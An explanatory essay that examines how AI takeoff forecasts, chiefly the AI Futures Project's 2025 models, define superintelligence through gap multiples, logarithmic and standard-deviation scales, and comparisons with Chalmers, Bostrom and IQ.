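# How takeoff forecasts define superintelligence in measurable terms

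## Takeoff forecasts and why they need a measurable endpoint

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them, and a takeoff forecast estimates how long that period will last. Governments and companies would have time to react to a takeoff that lasted decades, but almost none if it lasted a few weeks. *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion post, summarizes how the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration in his chapter on the subject. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one can take only minutes.

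A takeoff forecast estimates how long superintelligence will take to follow human-level machine intelligence, so it depends on what counts as superintelligence, which is hard to define. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, reports a survey that asked several groups of experts for this estimate, defining human-level machine intelligence as a machine that does most human jobs as well as a typical person. The combined sample gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. One of the groups gave 5% and 50%. Two respondents who expected AI to improve in exactly the same way could still differ this much if one counted a machine slightly better than any living scientist as superintelligent and the other required a machine that was far better. Readers can't tell from the percentages alone whether respondents disagreed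 about how AI will improve or about what counts as superintelligence.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most explicit attempt to fix the endpoint. Its members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of April 2025 in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, supplied the takeoff estimates behind the scenario, and in December of that year the group brought out a successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Between them the two forecasts use these milestones:

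- Automated coder (AC): an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. The April forecast has a stricter version, the superhuman coder (SC), which is as good as the company's best coder, 30 times faster, and cheap enough to run in 30 times the numbers of the company's researchers.
- Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): an AI that matches the best human AI researcher. The April version adds the same conditions on speed and numbers.
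- Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR): an AI whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one.
- Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Only the December model has this milestone.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): an AI that meets the twice-the-gap condition at virtually all cognitive tasks, not only AI research.

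In these forecasts, AI advances from one milestone to the next mostly through better software. Much of AI research consists of experiments. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on *AI 2027*, describes how a researcher thinks of a change to the training process, trains a new model with it, and checks whether it helped. Researchers have plenty of ideas, but training is expensive, so a lot depends on which experiments a lab runs. Skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results is called *research taste*, and some people at the big labs are known to have more of it than others.

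A successful experiment may let a lab reach the same performance with less computation. Forecasters measure such gains in *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A lab that halves the computation it needs for a given result doubles its effective compute without adding any chips.

Once AIs do all the research, improvements in their research taste and effective compute can reinforce each other. AIs with better taste learn more from each experiment, which raises effective compute and gives the next AIs even better taste. But good ideas also become harder to find. The AI Futures Project treats the balance between these two effects as the main factor in whether each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last. Further gains in coding matter less and less at this stage because compute for experiments is limited. The AI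 Futures Project's simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more hardware is available.

Each simulation produces a curve of research ability over time. To get a date for superintelligence from the curve, someone has to choose the level of ability that counts as superintelligence. Most runs cross a low threshold early, but if the threshold is set above the level where a run flattens out, that run never reaches superintelligence, even though its curve hasn't changed.

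The April forecast shows how much the choice of endpoint can matter. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a superhuman coder in March 2027 and no growth in training compute. Their median date is then November 2027 for a SIAR and April 2028 for ASI. The median time to superintelligence is therefore eight months if superintelligence at AI research is enough, and thirteen if the AI must be superintelligent at every cognitive task. The uncertainty grows far more than the median does. The 80% interval runs from May 2027 to 2034 for a SIAR, and from June 2027 to some time after 2100 for ASI.

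Those dates are based on estimates that human researchers without AI help, using fixed hardware, would need 19 years to get from SAR to SIAR and another 95 to get from SIAR to ASI. Kokotajlo and Lifland shorten these times using a *progress multiplier*, the number of times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone. They put it at 250 for a SIAR. At 250 times the human pace, 95 years of research would take about four and a half months. Their simulation, which lets the multiplier rise along the way, puts the two median dates five months apart. Moving the endpoint from SIAR to ASI therefore adds 95 years of human research but less than half a year to the median forecast, if the multiplier is roughly right. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment, and their 80% interval for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 years to a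 million years.

### The definitions in words

The idea of a machine far beyond human intelligence is much older than any attempt to forecast its arrival this way. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

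The word "far" hardly matters to Good's argument, since a machine only slightly better than its designers at design might be enough to start the process. But a forecast of how long the process takes needs a figure for "far", and Good didn't give one. "All" is awkward too, because a machine wouldn't qualify if a clever person could still keep up with it at even one activity.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided the idea into levels. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as the average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is far above the human level, and here the philosopher suggested a distance: at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If *I* stands for a measure of intelligence, the condition is

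*I*(AI++) − *I*(best human) ≥ *I*(best human) − *I*(mouse).

Chalmers's definition already measures one gap by another, since it requires superintelligence to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Replacing the mouse with the median researcher and requiring two such gaps instead of one would give very nearly the definition of a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR).

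Chalmers did not specify the intelligence measure *I*. He openly assumed, for the sake of argument, that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system. He also noted that if the argument for an explosion works on one measure, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. One of his remedies was to require a fixed multiple of human intelligence, "100 times, say", but that only helps if people would recognise a hundredfold difference on the chosen measure as superintelligence. The comparison with a mouse is also a problem, because a mouse does no AI research and so scores zero on that task. Measured as a ratio, the gap between the mouse and the best human is then infinite.

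Chalmers also gave a version of the argument that doesn't require general intelligence. It needs one capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are better at building systems with even more, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first. The AI Futures milestones fit this pattern fairly well. Skill at AI research is the capacity that amplifies itself, and the step from SIAR to ASI depends on all other abilities rising with it. The link between research skill and other abilities is the weaker one in the forecasts too, and the AI Futures Project calls its own translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

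Later writers most often start from Bostrom's definition. He tentatively defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and called this a rough characterization. It was enough for his purpose, which was to exclude systems that excel at only one thing, such as the chess program Deep Fritz. But a modeller would have to decide what "greatly" means, how many exceptions "virtually" allows, and whose interest counts. The comparison group also varies. On the same page, Bostrom describes an "engineering superintelligence" as vastly better than the best current human minds in engineering, while the general definition refers only to "humans".

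A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* wrote that modeling an intelligence explosion requires a way to measure intelligence. If one computer finds twice as many square roots as another in the same time, it might count as twice as smart. Or it might count as smarter by some constant amount, because the extra power lets it forecast the weather a few days further ahead. Another commenter proposed measuring economically useful output, and a third replied that the economy might not survive superintelligence in a form that would make this measure meaningful.

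### Ten researchers

An invented example shows what a measurable version involves. A lab counts the useful findings that each of its ten researchers produces in a year. One researcher produces 1, two produce 2 each, four produce 4 each, two produce 8 each, and one produces 16.

The *median* is the middle value when the researchers are ranked by output, here 4. The best researcher's output raises the average to 5.3. A *percentile* gives the share of the group below a certain value. Nine of the ten researchers produce less than 16, so the best researcher is at about the 90th percentile.

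A plot of the raw findings is lopsided, with seven people at 4 or below and a long tail to the right. A plot of the number of doublings above 1 is symmetrical, with one person at 0, two at 1, four at 2, two at 3 and one at 4. This is roughly a *normal distribution*, or bell curve, with most values near the middle and few at either end. A quantity whose logarithm has this shape follows a *lognormal distribution*. The *standard deviation* (SD) measures how widely values spread around the average, and is about 1.1 doublings in this example. On a normal curve, about 84% of people fall below the point one SD above the median, and about 98% fall below two SD above it. For a lognormal quantity, each further SD multiplies the output by the same factor, which is a little more than two in this lab.

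With the median researcher in place of the mouse, Chalmers's condition requires the AI to be as far beyond the best researcher as the best is beyond the median. The best researcher makes 12 more findings a year than the median, so if the gap is measured as a difference, the threshold is 16 + 12 = 28 findings a year. The best also makes 4 times as many findings as the median, so if the gap is measured as a ratio, the threshold is 16 × 4 = 64. Both measures fit the condition's wording equally well. An AI that has just matched the best researcher and doubles its output every six months would pass the first threshold in a little under five months and the second in a year.

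### The parts of a measurable definition

With *B* for the position of the best person on some scale, *M* for the position of the median person and *k* for the gap multiple, a threshold of this kind is

threshold = *B* + *k* × (*B* − *M*).

Before applying the formula, a forecaster has to choose a scale, a reference group, two reference points and a multiple. The scale matters because findings and doublings gave different answers even for ten people with known output. The reference group is the set of people among whom *B* and *M* are found. The best of ten thousand researchers will usually be further above the median than the best of ten, so a larger group tends to raise the threshold even if the typical researcher is no different. The reference points need not be the median and the best, as Chalmers's mouse shows, but both must have a position on the scale. Chalmers's comparison amounts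 to a multiple of 1 and the AI Futures forecasts use 2, but the same formula works with other multiples.

The formula also leaves out some conditions, including the range of tasks on which ASI must meet the standard. The April forecast requires ASI to meet its standard at every cognitive task, while the December model requires this at virtually all of them. This difference matters more if some tasks leave little room to outperform the best humans. Second Thoughts mentions the view that computers can be much better than grandmasters at chess but may not be able to beat the best humans by as much at messier work such as forecasting. A single task like that would make ASI in the April sense permanently unattainable.

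Chalmers stipulated that a system which merely runs faster is no more intelligent, but Kokotajlo and Lifland include both speed and compute in their milestones. They require their AI researchers to finish tasks 30 times faster than the best human, and the company to be able to run the required number of copies on 5% of its compute. They add these requirements because the milestones need to indicate the pace of research. An AI with superb research taste that used a whole data centre to produce one idea a month could satisfy a definition based on ability alone and barely change that pace.

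## The 2025 definition: twice the gap between the median and the best researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) relative to the research staff of a leading AI company. The SIAR's lead over the best of these researchers is twice the gap between the best and the median, so it stands two gaps above the best and three above the median. An easy mistake is to count the two gaps from the median, which puts the SIAR only one gap above the best researcher, as if the multiple were 1.

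Kokotajlo and Lifland state the condition twice. They first compare AIs, saying that the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a SIAR is twice the step to a SAR from an automated median researcher, an AI that can do the median researcher's job. They then explain "2x" by comparing the company's human researchers. The two statements match only if the automated median researcher is as fast as the SAR, because otherwise the gap between those two AIs would include a 30-fold difference in speed. A SIAR doesn't need to be faster than a SAR, so Kokotajlo and Lifland presumably want to leave speed out of the comparison.

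### What the gap measures

The gap is in skill at the cognitive tasks of AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat this skill as roughly the value of a researcher's labour. They leave out compute bottlenecks, such as time lost waiting for chips to run the next experiment.

Leaving bottlenecks out of the definition makes a large difference. They estimate that if everyone at a company worked 30 times faster, its software would improve only about 7 times faster, since the staff would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour they worked. Their improvement would be 30-fold when measured by the value of their labour, but only about 7-fold when measured by their progress. If bottlenecks counted, the same AI might also qualify as a SIAR at a company with plenty of chips and fall short at one with few.

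Kokotajlo and Lifland don't separate labour from research progress when they quantify the gap, though. Their ratio of the best researcher to the median is 6.25 for overall research skill and 3.25 for research taste alone. Both figures come from asking AI researchers how much faster research would go with better colleagues, and respondents probably allowed for the time that even excellent colleagues spend waiting for experiments. The simplified model behind the forecast also expresses the value of labour through differences in research progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland's best guess is that using labour directly would give roughly the same results, but they don't show a calculation.

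### Why logarithms

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the gap on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances. They explain in a footnote that plain labour, without the logarithm, would fit the distribution of AI researchers' abilities worse. Their simplified model assumes that the value of labour within the company is lognormal.

The forecasters have doubts about how well a lognormal distribution fits the weaker researchers. A company tries to hire only people above some cutoff, and the forecasters infer from salaries that the best researcher exceeds the median by a much larger ratio than the median exceeds the weakest. In a lognormal distribution, the two ratios would be about equal. They ignored the problem for lack of time, but it has little effect on the definition, which uses only the median and the best researcher.

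A more serious limit is that the footnote justifies the scale by the spread of human ability, while the definition applies it to an AI outside that spread. A logarithmic scale may fit a few hundred researchers very well without establishing how much better than the best of them an AI has to be before it is "twice as far" ahead. Chalmers's worry about rescaling applies here too, because another scale could fit the same researchers almost as well and put the threshold somewhere else.

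Logarithms also simplify the forecast, though Kokotajlo and Lifland don't mention this as a reason for choosing them. Their model assumes that each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the value of the AIs' labour by the same factor, so equal gaps on a logarithmic scale take equal numbers of doublings. If they can estimate how many doublings take AIs from the level of the median researcher to that of the best, they can double that number to get the requirement for a SIAR.

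Another argument for logarithms is that they make mixing labour and progress less damaging than it first looks. Suppose that, because of bottlenecks, progress rises with the square root of the value of labour, and that the best researcher's labour is worth 9 times the median's. The best researcher then makes 3 times the median researcher's progress. An AI two gaps above the best researcher does labour worth 81 times the best researcher's, so it makes 9 times the progress. Each gap in progress is a factor of 3, so 9 times is also two gaps. The same AI therefore meets the condition on both scales, as it would if progress rose with any other fixed power of the value of labour.

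If the gap is a plain difference, the threshold depends on whether the forecaster measures labour or progress. Suppose progress is the square root of labour, the median researcher's labour is 1 and the best researcher's is 9. The gap is 8, so the threshold is 9 + 16 = 25, and an AI at that level makes 5 times the median's progress. Measured in progress, the best researcher is at 3 and the gap is 2, so the threshold is 3 + 4 = 7 times the median's progress. Logarithms give the same threshold on both scales, as long as the bottlenecks don't tighten as the AIs improve. If they do tighten, progress no longer follows a fixed power of labour and the two scales will disagree again.

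### Three readings of "2x"

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain "2x" in two ways that aren't equivalent. Under the first, the AI's lead over the top researcher is "2 doublings more" than that researcher's lead over the median. Under the second, given in brackets, the difference is "2x greater in log space", so the AI's lead contains twice as many doublings rather than two more.

The forecast's ratio of 3.25 between the best researcher and the median is a gap of about 1.7 doublings. If the AI's lead over the best researcher is twice that gap, or 3.4 doublings, the AI is at 3.25 × 3.25, or about 10.6 times the best researcher and 34 times the median. If the lead is two doublings more than the gap, or 3.7 doublings, the AI is at 3.25 × 4 = 13 times the best researcher and 42 times the median.

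A reader who overlooked the logarithms would get a third answer. If the median researcher's labour is worth 1 and the best researcher's is worth 3.25, the difference is 2.25. Adding twice that difference to the best researcher's value gives 3.25 + 4.5 = 7.75, or about 2.4 times the best. This is a natural way to read the scenario in *AI 2027*. Second Thoughts quotes the passage in which a SIAR-level system called Agent-5 arrives. That passage doesn't mention logarithms and describes the AI as twice as far beyond the best human genius as the genius is beyond a typical scientist at the company.

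The table gives the general formula for each reading, with *R* for the ratio of the best researcher to the median.

| Reading of "2x" | AI as a multiple of the best researcher | *R* = 3.25 | *R* = 6.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the gap in logarithms | *R*² | 10.6 | 39 |
| Two doublings more than the gap | 4*R* | 13 | 25 |
| Twice the plain difference | 3 − 2/*R* | 2.4 | 2.7 |

If the gap is measured by subtraction, the threshold is always less than three times the best researcher's level, however far the best researcher is ahead of the median. If the best researcher is 3.25 times as good as the median, an AI at the threshold is less than 3.25 times as good as the best researcher. That is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo and Lifland's description of the AI as "vastly better" than the best human researchers.

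Which of the other two readings gives the higher threshold depends on the ratio. At 3.25, adding two doublings gives the higher one. At 6.25, doubling the gap does, with a threshold of 39 times the best researcher (244 times the median), compared with 25 times the best (156 times the median) from adding two doublings. The two readings agree only when the best researcher is exactly four times as good as the median, because the gap is then two doublings. In the invented lab of ten researchers, the median is 4 findings a year and the best is 16, so both readings put the threshold at 256 findings a year. The plain difference puts it at 40.

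Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculations show which reading they intend. To estimate how much more a SIAR would speed up research than a SAR, they take the step to be two median-to-best jumps by definition, so they square 3.25 and round the result to 10. Elsewhere in the forecast, they describe a SIAR as roughly ten times better than a SAR.

Their estimate of 19 years of human research between SAR and SIAR also uses the doubled gap. They assume that reaching the automated median researcher takes a total of 10 years of research at the 2025 pace, and that reaching a SAR takes 5 more years in their central case. Crossing the gap once therefore multiplies total research by 1.5. Crossing twice the gap applies that factor twice, so the total has to grow from 15 to 15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75 years, which takes just under 19 more years. The calculation doesn't use the ratio between the best and the median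 researcher. It needs only the effort to cross the gap once and the multiple of 2, because the AI's lead is defined as a multiple of the gap. If the lead were defined as "the gap plus two doublings", the calculation would also need the size of the gap.

The phrase "2 doublings more" therefore looks like a mistake for twice as many doublings. Eli Lifland instead says in an August 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that a superintelligence needs a lead over the best human "two times bigger" than the best human's lead over the median.

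Choosing which ratio to square is harder. The definition covers skill at all the applicable cognitive tasks, including coding, so 6.25 seems the closer match. Kokotajlo and Lifland use 3.25 because they expect engineering to stop being the bottleneck once AIs pass the SAR level, which leaves research taste as the skill that matters. That is a reasonable way to estimate the effect on progress, but it means their "roughly ten times better" describes a SIAR's research taste. The same definition applied to research skill as a whole gives 39 times.

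For taste, at least, the number has a fairly concrete meaning. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a researcher with ten times better taste as one who needs a tenth of the experimental resources to make the same algorithmic progress. A lab that ran a hundred experiments under its best researcher could make as much progress with ten of the same size under a SIAR.

### From one job to every cognitive task

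Kokotajlo and Lifland define artificial superintelligence (ASI) by comparison with whole professions rather than the company's researchers. At every cognitive task, an ASI must be "2x better" relative to the best human professional than the best professional is relative to the median one. The median of a whole field is usually lower than that of a company that hires selectively, so an ASI must meet a higher standard than a SIAR even at AI research.

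The wording for ASI is looser than for a SIAR. Just before the condition, they describe ASI as "Roughly, an SAR but for every cognitive task". A SAR only has to match the best human researcher in quality, so an AI could fit this description without being better than the best professional at any task, apart from its speed and numbers. This would be close to what the AI Futures Project later called a Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a milestone that comes before ASI. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says that a TED-AI only has to beat the top experts, while superintelligence has to be much better than them.

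"SAR" may be a mistake for "SIAR", or it may be meant to carry over the conditions on speed and copies, which the sentence about ASI doesn't repeat. The calculations again fit the stricter reading better. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the distance from SIAR to ASI by asking what it takes to get two median-to-best jumps above the best human in the whole field, and then adding an allowance for extending that level of skill to every other task.

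The 2025 definition of superintelligence doesn't repeat that the gap is in logarithms, or that it measures the value of labour. For AI research, a reader can carry both over from the definition of a SIAR, but for "every cognitive task" the choice of scale can decide whether the standard is possible to meet. Suppose the median professional proofreader catches 90 of every 100 errors and the best catches 98. Adding twice the plain difference to the best score would require catching 114 errors out of 100. Using logarithms of errors caught doesn't help, since two more gaps would require about 116. If the scale is errors missed, the median misses 10 and the best misses 2, a factor of 5. On a logarithmic scale, two more gaps then mean missing a twenty-fifth as many as the best, or 8 errors in every 10,000, which is demanding but possible. Measuring the value of the proofreader's labour might give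 yet another result, depending on what a missed error costs the people paying for the work.

The short descriptions are also ambiguous, though less seriously. Kokotajlo and Lifland call an ASI "much better" than the best human in their summary and "vastly better" in their list of definitions, although the numerical condition is the same. Their forecast calls a SIAR "vastly better", while Lifland called it "much better" on AXRP. They probably mean the same thing by both phrases, but readers may differ on how large a gap either one implies. Second Thoughts takes "much better" and describes feats that would seem miraculous to Einstein or Steve Jobs. It is far from obvious that an AI that gets ten times as much out of each experiment would seem miraculous to the best researcher at an AI company, and one that gets 2.4 times as much almost certainly wouldn't.

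### Why two gaps

Kokotajlo and Lifland give no reason for setting the gap multiple at 2. The AI Futures Project kept that multiple in its December 2025 model but changed the scale. Lifland doesn't explain the number on AXRP either. Filan suggests that superintelligence is a separate milestone from TED-AI because it takes a while to get from the level of the top experts to far above it, and Lifland agrees, especially if there is no very fast explosion in software. This is a good reason to have a milestone some way above the best human, but it would equally justify a multiple of 1.5 or 4.

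Kokotajlo and Lifland come closest to justifying this definition in a part of the April forecast about a different question, how high research ability could eventually go. They appeal to Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the unseen part of a distribution should be about as large as the part already seen. They speculate that the best research ability any human could have may be about as far above today's top geniuses as those geniuses are above their more normal peers. If there were a thousand Earths, or a million, one of them might have someone with perhaps ten times better research taste than anyone alive. They note that this corresponds loosely to a SIAR, and they call the argument hand-wavy and highly speculative.

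Taken at face value, this supports a multiple of 1, because the unseen stretch is as long as the one already seen. It could support a multiple of 2 if the "normal peers" are AI researchers worldwide, not the staff of one company. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a frontier company has at least 3 times the research taste of the median AI researcher in the world. The company's best researcher is about 3 times better again, or about ten times better than the world median. Moving one worldwide gap above the best researcher therefore means improving about tenfold, as does moving up two of the company's own gaps. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't derive the 2 this way, but the numbers fit. If this is the reason for the 2, it partly makes up for measuring the gap inside an unusually strong group. The same reasoning wouldn't justify a 2 in the definition of ASI, where the gap already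 covers a whole profession.

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts of *AI 2027* to make them more engaging, does not specify how far superhuman ability would exceed the best human's. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post that gives only his own opinions, he pictures skill at persuasion as a line from an ordinary person through a very good salesman to Steve Jobs, and suggests that a superhuman persuader might be "another step (or two, or three)" further along. He argues that the limit of human talent is unlikely to be the limit of ability itself.

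The multiple has a large effect on the threshold because it is an exponent. Each additional gap multiplies the threshold by the ratio of the best researcher to the median.

| Gap multiple | Times the best (*R* = 3.25) | Times the median (*R* = 3.25) | Times the best (*R* = 6.25) | Times the median (*R* = 6.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 10.6 | 6.25 | 39 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 34 | 39 | 244 |
| 3 | 34 | 112 | 244 | 1,526 |

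With a multiple of 1, the AI would lead the company's best researcher by as much as the best leads the median, a gap that everyone who works there has some sense of. But it would be odd to call that superintelligence when one person at the company already has a lead that large over half of the staff. With a multiple of 2, the lead would be larger than the gap between the median and the best, so nobody there could recognise it from experience with their colleagues. With a multiple of 3, an AI that got ten times as much from every experiment as the best researcher alive would still be less than a third of the way to the threshold, or about two thirds of the way on a logarithmic scale.

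Uncertainty about the ratio can matter as much as the choice of multiple. With a ratio of 3.25, raising the multiple from 2 to 3 moves the threshold from about 10.6 to 34 times the best researcher. If the multiple stays at 2 but the ratio is 6.25, the threshold is about 39 times the best researcher.

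## The standard-deviation version of the gap

To use the April definition, a forecaster first has to put a value on researchers' labour. The December 2025 model avoids this by ranking people and AIs instead. It keeps the gap multiple of 2 but measures the gap in standard deviations (SD), and it gets the SD from ranks alone. The AI Futures Project gives the procedure in a footnote, which comes to four steps:

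1. Imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the reference group. For a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), the reference group is the company's research staff. The footnote suggests picturing the extra people as coming from parallel Earths.
2. Find the AI's percentile among these imagined people.
3. Convert the percentile into SD with the inverse of the normal curve. The curve gives the share of people below any number of SD, and its inverse gives the number of SD for any share. A share of 84% becomes 1 SD, for example, and 99.9% becomes 3.1 SD.
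4. Place the top human and the median human on the same scale, and check whether the AI's lead over the top human is twice the top human's lead over the median.

With *s* for the number of SD above the median, the condition is

*s*(AI) − *s*(top) = 2 × (*s*(top) − *s*(median)).

The median person is at 0, so the AI has to be three times as many SDs above the median as the top human is. The equation also removes the ambiguity of "2x" in the April wording.

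### The procedure in a small lab

The invented lab of ten researchers shows why the forecaster needs imaginary people. The lab's best researcher makes 16 useful findings a year. An AI that makes 17 and an AI that makes 17,000 would both rank above all ten, so their ranks can differ only if the forecaster also includes researchers the lab might have employed but didn't.

Suppose the process that filled the lab produces researchers whose yearly findings follow a lognormal distribution, with the same median and SD as the ten actual researchers (4 findings and 1.1 doublings). The best researcher is two doublings above the median, or 1.8 SD, and about one imagined researcher in 30 would do better. An AI that makes 64 findings a year is four doublings above the median, or 3.7 SD, and about one imagined researcher in 7,700 would beat it. This AI falls short of the threshold, which is three times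 as many SDs above the median as the best researcher, or about 5.5 SD. An AI reaches the threshold with 256 findings a year, which one imagined researcher in 46 million would exceed.

This procedure uses "SD" in an unusual way. Ordinarily, an SD is an amount of something, such as findings. The lab's raw findings have an average of 5.3 and an SD of 4.2, so the ordinary calculation puts the best researcher about two and a half SD above average. The procedure puts the same person at 1.8 SD because it uses only rank.

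An advantage of using ranks is that rescaling can't change them, which seems to answer Chalmers's worry. If a forecaster counts doublings instead of findings, the researchers stay in the same order, so their percentiles don't change. Proofreaders also stay in the same order whether someone counts the errors they catch or the errors they miss.

### One in 10²⁰

The December model puts the top researcher at about the 99.9th percentile, or 3.1 SD above the median. The threshold for a SIAR is then 3 × 3.1 = 9.3 SD.

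On a normal curve, each additional standard deviation above the mean reduces the share of people who score higher by a larger factor. About one person in a thousand is above 3.1 SD, one in 3.5 billion is above 6.2 SD, and one in 1.4 × 10²⁰ is above 9.3 SD.

No real population is anywhere near that size. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022. The bureau's demographers combined estimates of the population at various dates since 190,000 BCE with assumed birth rates. They have no demographic data for more than 99% of that time, and they suspect their method undercounts. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* also says that 117 billion seems far too small.

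Undercounting the number of people ever born would make little difference. If all of them had gone through the process that produces the company's researchers, the best would typically be about 6.7 SD above the median. The population would have to be about a billion times larger to be likely to include one person above 9.3 SD. Even if demographers had missed 999 of every 1,000 births, the true population would still be about a million times too small.

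The percentile also causes a rounding problem in software. Written as a decimal, the share of people below 9.3 SD starts with twenty nines. Standard double-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the inverse normal function returns infinity for 1. A programmer can avoid this by storing the share of people above the AI instead, but someone still has to determine that share.

The model's simulations move the AI up the standard-deviation (SD) scale as effective compute grows, and convert its position into research taste by assuming that taste is lognormal. The percentile defines what the SDs mean, but the simulations don't include a count of people.

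### When the two versions agree

The SD version and the labour-value version give exactly the same threshold if the value of researchers' labour is lognormal. In that case, a researcher *s* SD above the median does labour worth *V*, where

log *V* = *m* + *d* × *s*.

Here *m* is the logarithm of the median researcher's labour value, and *d* is the amount each further SD adds to it. An AI at the December threshold has three times the top researcher's *s*, so its logarithm is three times as far above *m* as the top researcher's. The logarithm is the same for an AI at Kokotajlo and Lifland's April threshold. Both versions therefore require *R*² times the best researcher's labour value and *R*³ times the median's, where *R* is the ratio of the best researcher's labour value to the median's.

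Under a lognormal distribution, how good the AI must be does not depend on the best researcher being at 3.1 SD. If the best researcher were at 2.5 SD and still 3.25 times as good as the median, the AI would have to be at 7.5 SD instead of 9.3, but its labour would still have to be worth 10.6 times the best researcher's. The rank of one in 10²⁰, which corresponds to 9.3 SD, therefore has no effect on how good the AI must be.

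The choice between the April and December thresholds has a large effect under other distributions. The April threshold is *R*² for any distribution, while the December threshold depends on how capable a hypothetical person at 9.3 SD would be. The table compares the two thresholds when the best researcher is at 3.1 SD and 3.25 times as good as the median.

| Distribution of labour value | December threshold (times the best) | April threshold (times the best) |
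|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Normal | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| Power law | about 1,700 | 10.6 |
| Any shape with a ceiling at 5 times the median | at most 1.5 | 10.6 |

If labour value is normally distributed, each SD adds a fixed amount rather than multiplying by a fixed factor. The December threshold then equals the plain difference that a reader might have taken April's "2x" to mean. Under a power law, ability rises by the same percentage, here about 54%, with each tenfold increase in rarity. Going from one in a thousand to one in 10²⁰ takes seventeen such increases, so the threshold becomes enormous. With a ceiling, even an imagined person is at most five times as good as the median, so an AI can pass the threshold while barely beating the best real researcher.

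The two versions could also agree by coincidence for one particular top researcher. Aside from some contrived curves, they agree wherever the top researcher is only if the logarithm of ability rises by the same amount with every SD. Good data on a company's staff might rule out some of the shapes in the table, but it can't test them above 3.1 SD, where there is nobody to measure.

### The comparison with IQ

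IQ tests convert ranks to scores on a normal curve in much the same way. A publisher gives the test to a large sample of people and ranks their raw results. Each rank gets the matching score on a normal curve with an average of 100 and an SD of 15. If IQ measured research skill, the top researcher at 3.1 SD would score about 147 and a SIAR would score about 240. A sample of 2,000 people contains only about three who are more than 3 SD above the average, so no publisher could work out what performance corresponds to a score of 240.

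Test publishers fit IQ scores to a bell curve whatever the raw results look like. Suppose the median person answers 41 questions correctly, a person at the 84th percentile answers 43, and a person at the 98th answers 70. Their IQs are about 100, 115 and 130. The two steps are equal in IQ, but the first is a difference of 2 questions and the second is a difference of 27. The number of correct answers may also be a poor measure of ability, since some questions are harder than others, but the ranking doesn't show that the two steps are equal differences in ability. The same is true of SD steps on the December scale.

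The threshold also depends heavily on the choice of a normal curve. The logistic curve is also symmetrical and bell-shaped but has somewhat heavier tails, and a position on it is the logarithm of the odds. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has odds of 999 to 1 of beating a random imagined colleague. Going three times as far along the logistic scale means cubing those odds, which gives about a billion to one. "Twice the gap" would then require a rank of one in a billion instead of one in 10²⁰. About eight people would have that rank in a population the size of today's world population. If the forecaster used plain percentiles instead, the threshold would be 99.9 + 2 × 49.9 = 199.7, which no AI could reach.

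The standard-deviation version uses ranks, which don't depend on a scale, but it still needs a scale to define "twice as far." The forecaster chooses that scale by choosing the curve. The best reason to choose the normal curve is that they believe the logarithm of ability is normally distributed. Anyone who believes that can use the April definition instead and get the same answer without imagining any extra people.

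In *Comments on General, Artificial, and Super-Intelligence*, the psychologist Steven Pinker defends IQ as a measure of differences among humans "within the restricted range they occupy" but considers it irrelevant to AI. His point about range applies to the December model, because two thirds of the distance from the median researcher to a SIAR lies above the top human. Another part of his objection doesn't apply, since the model ranks researchers on research and doesn't need general intelligence to be a single quantity.

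People who picture AI passing through human levels of intelligence usually imagine a different kind of scale. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses an imaginary "IQ" scale with rats at 10, chimps at 30, average humans at 100 and Einstein at 200, and warns that IQ doesn't work this way. On a real IQ scale, a score of 10 is 6 SD below average, and about one person in a billion would score lower. A scale based on human ranks can't properly place a rat, and it may not be able to place a superintelligence either. On the imaginary scale, a superintelligence twice as far above Einstein as Einstein is above the average human would score 400, with no need for percentiles, but nobody has a way to measure intelligence on such a scale.

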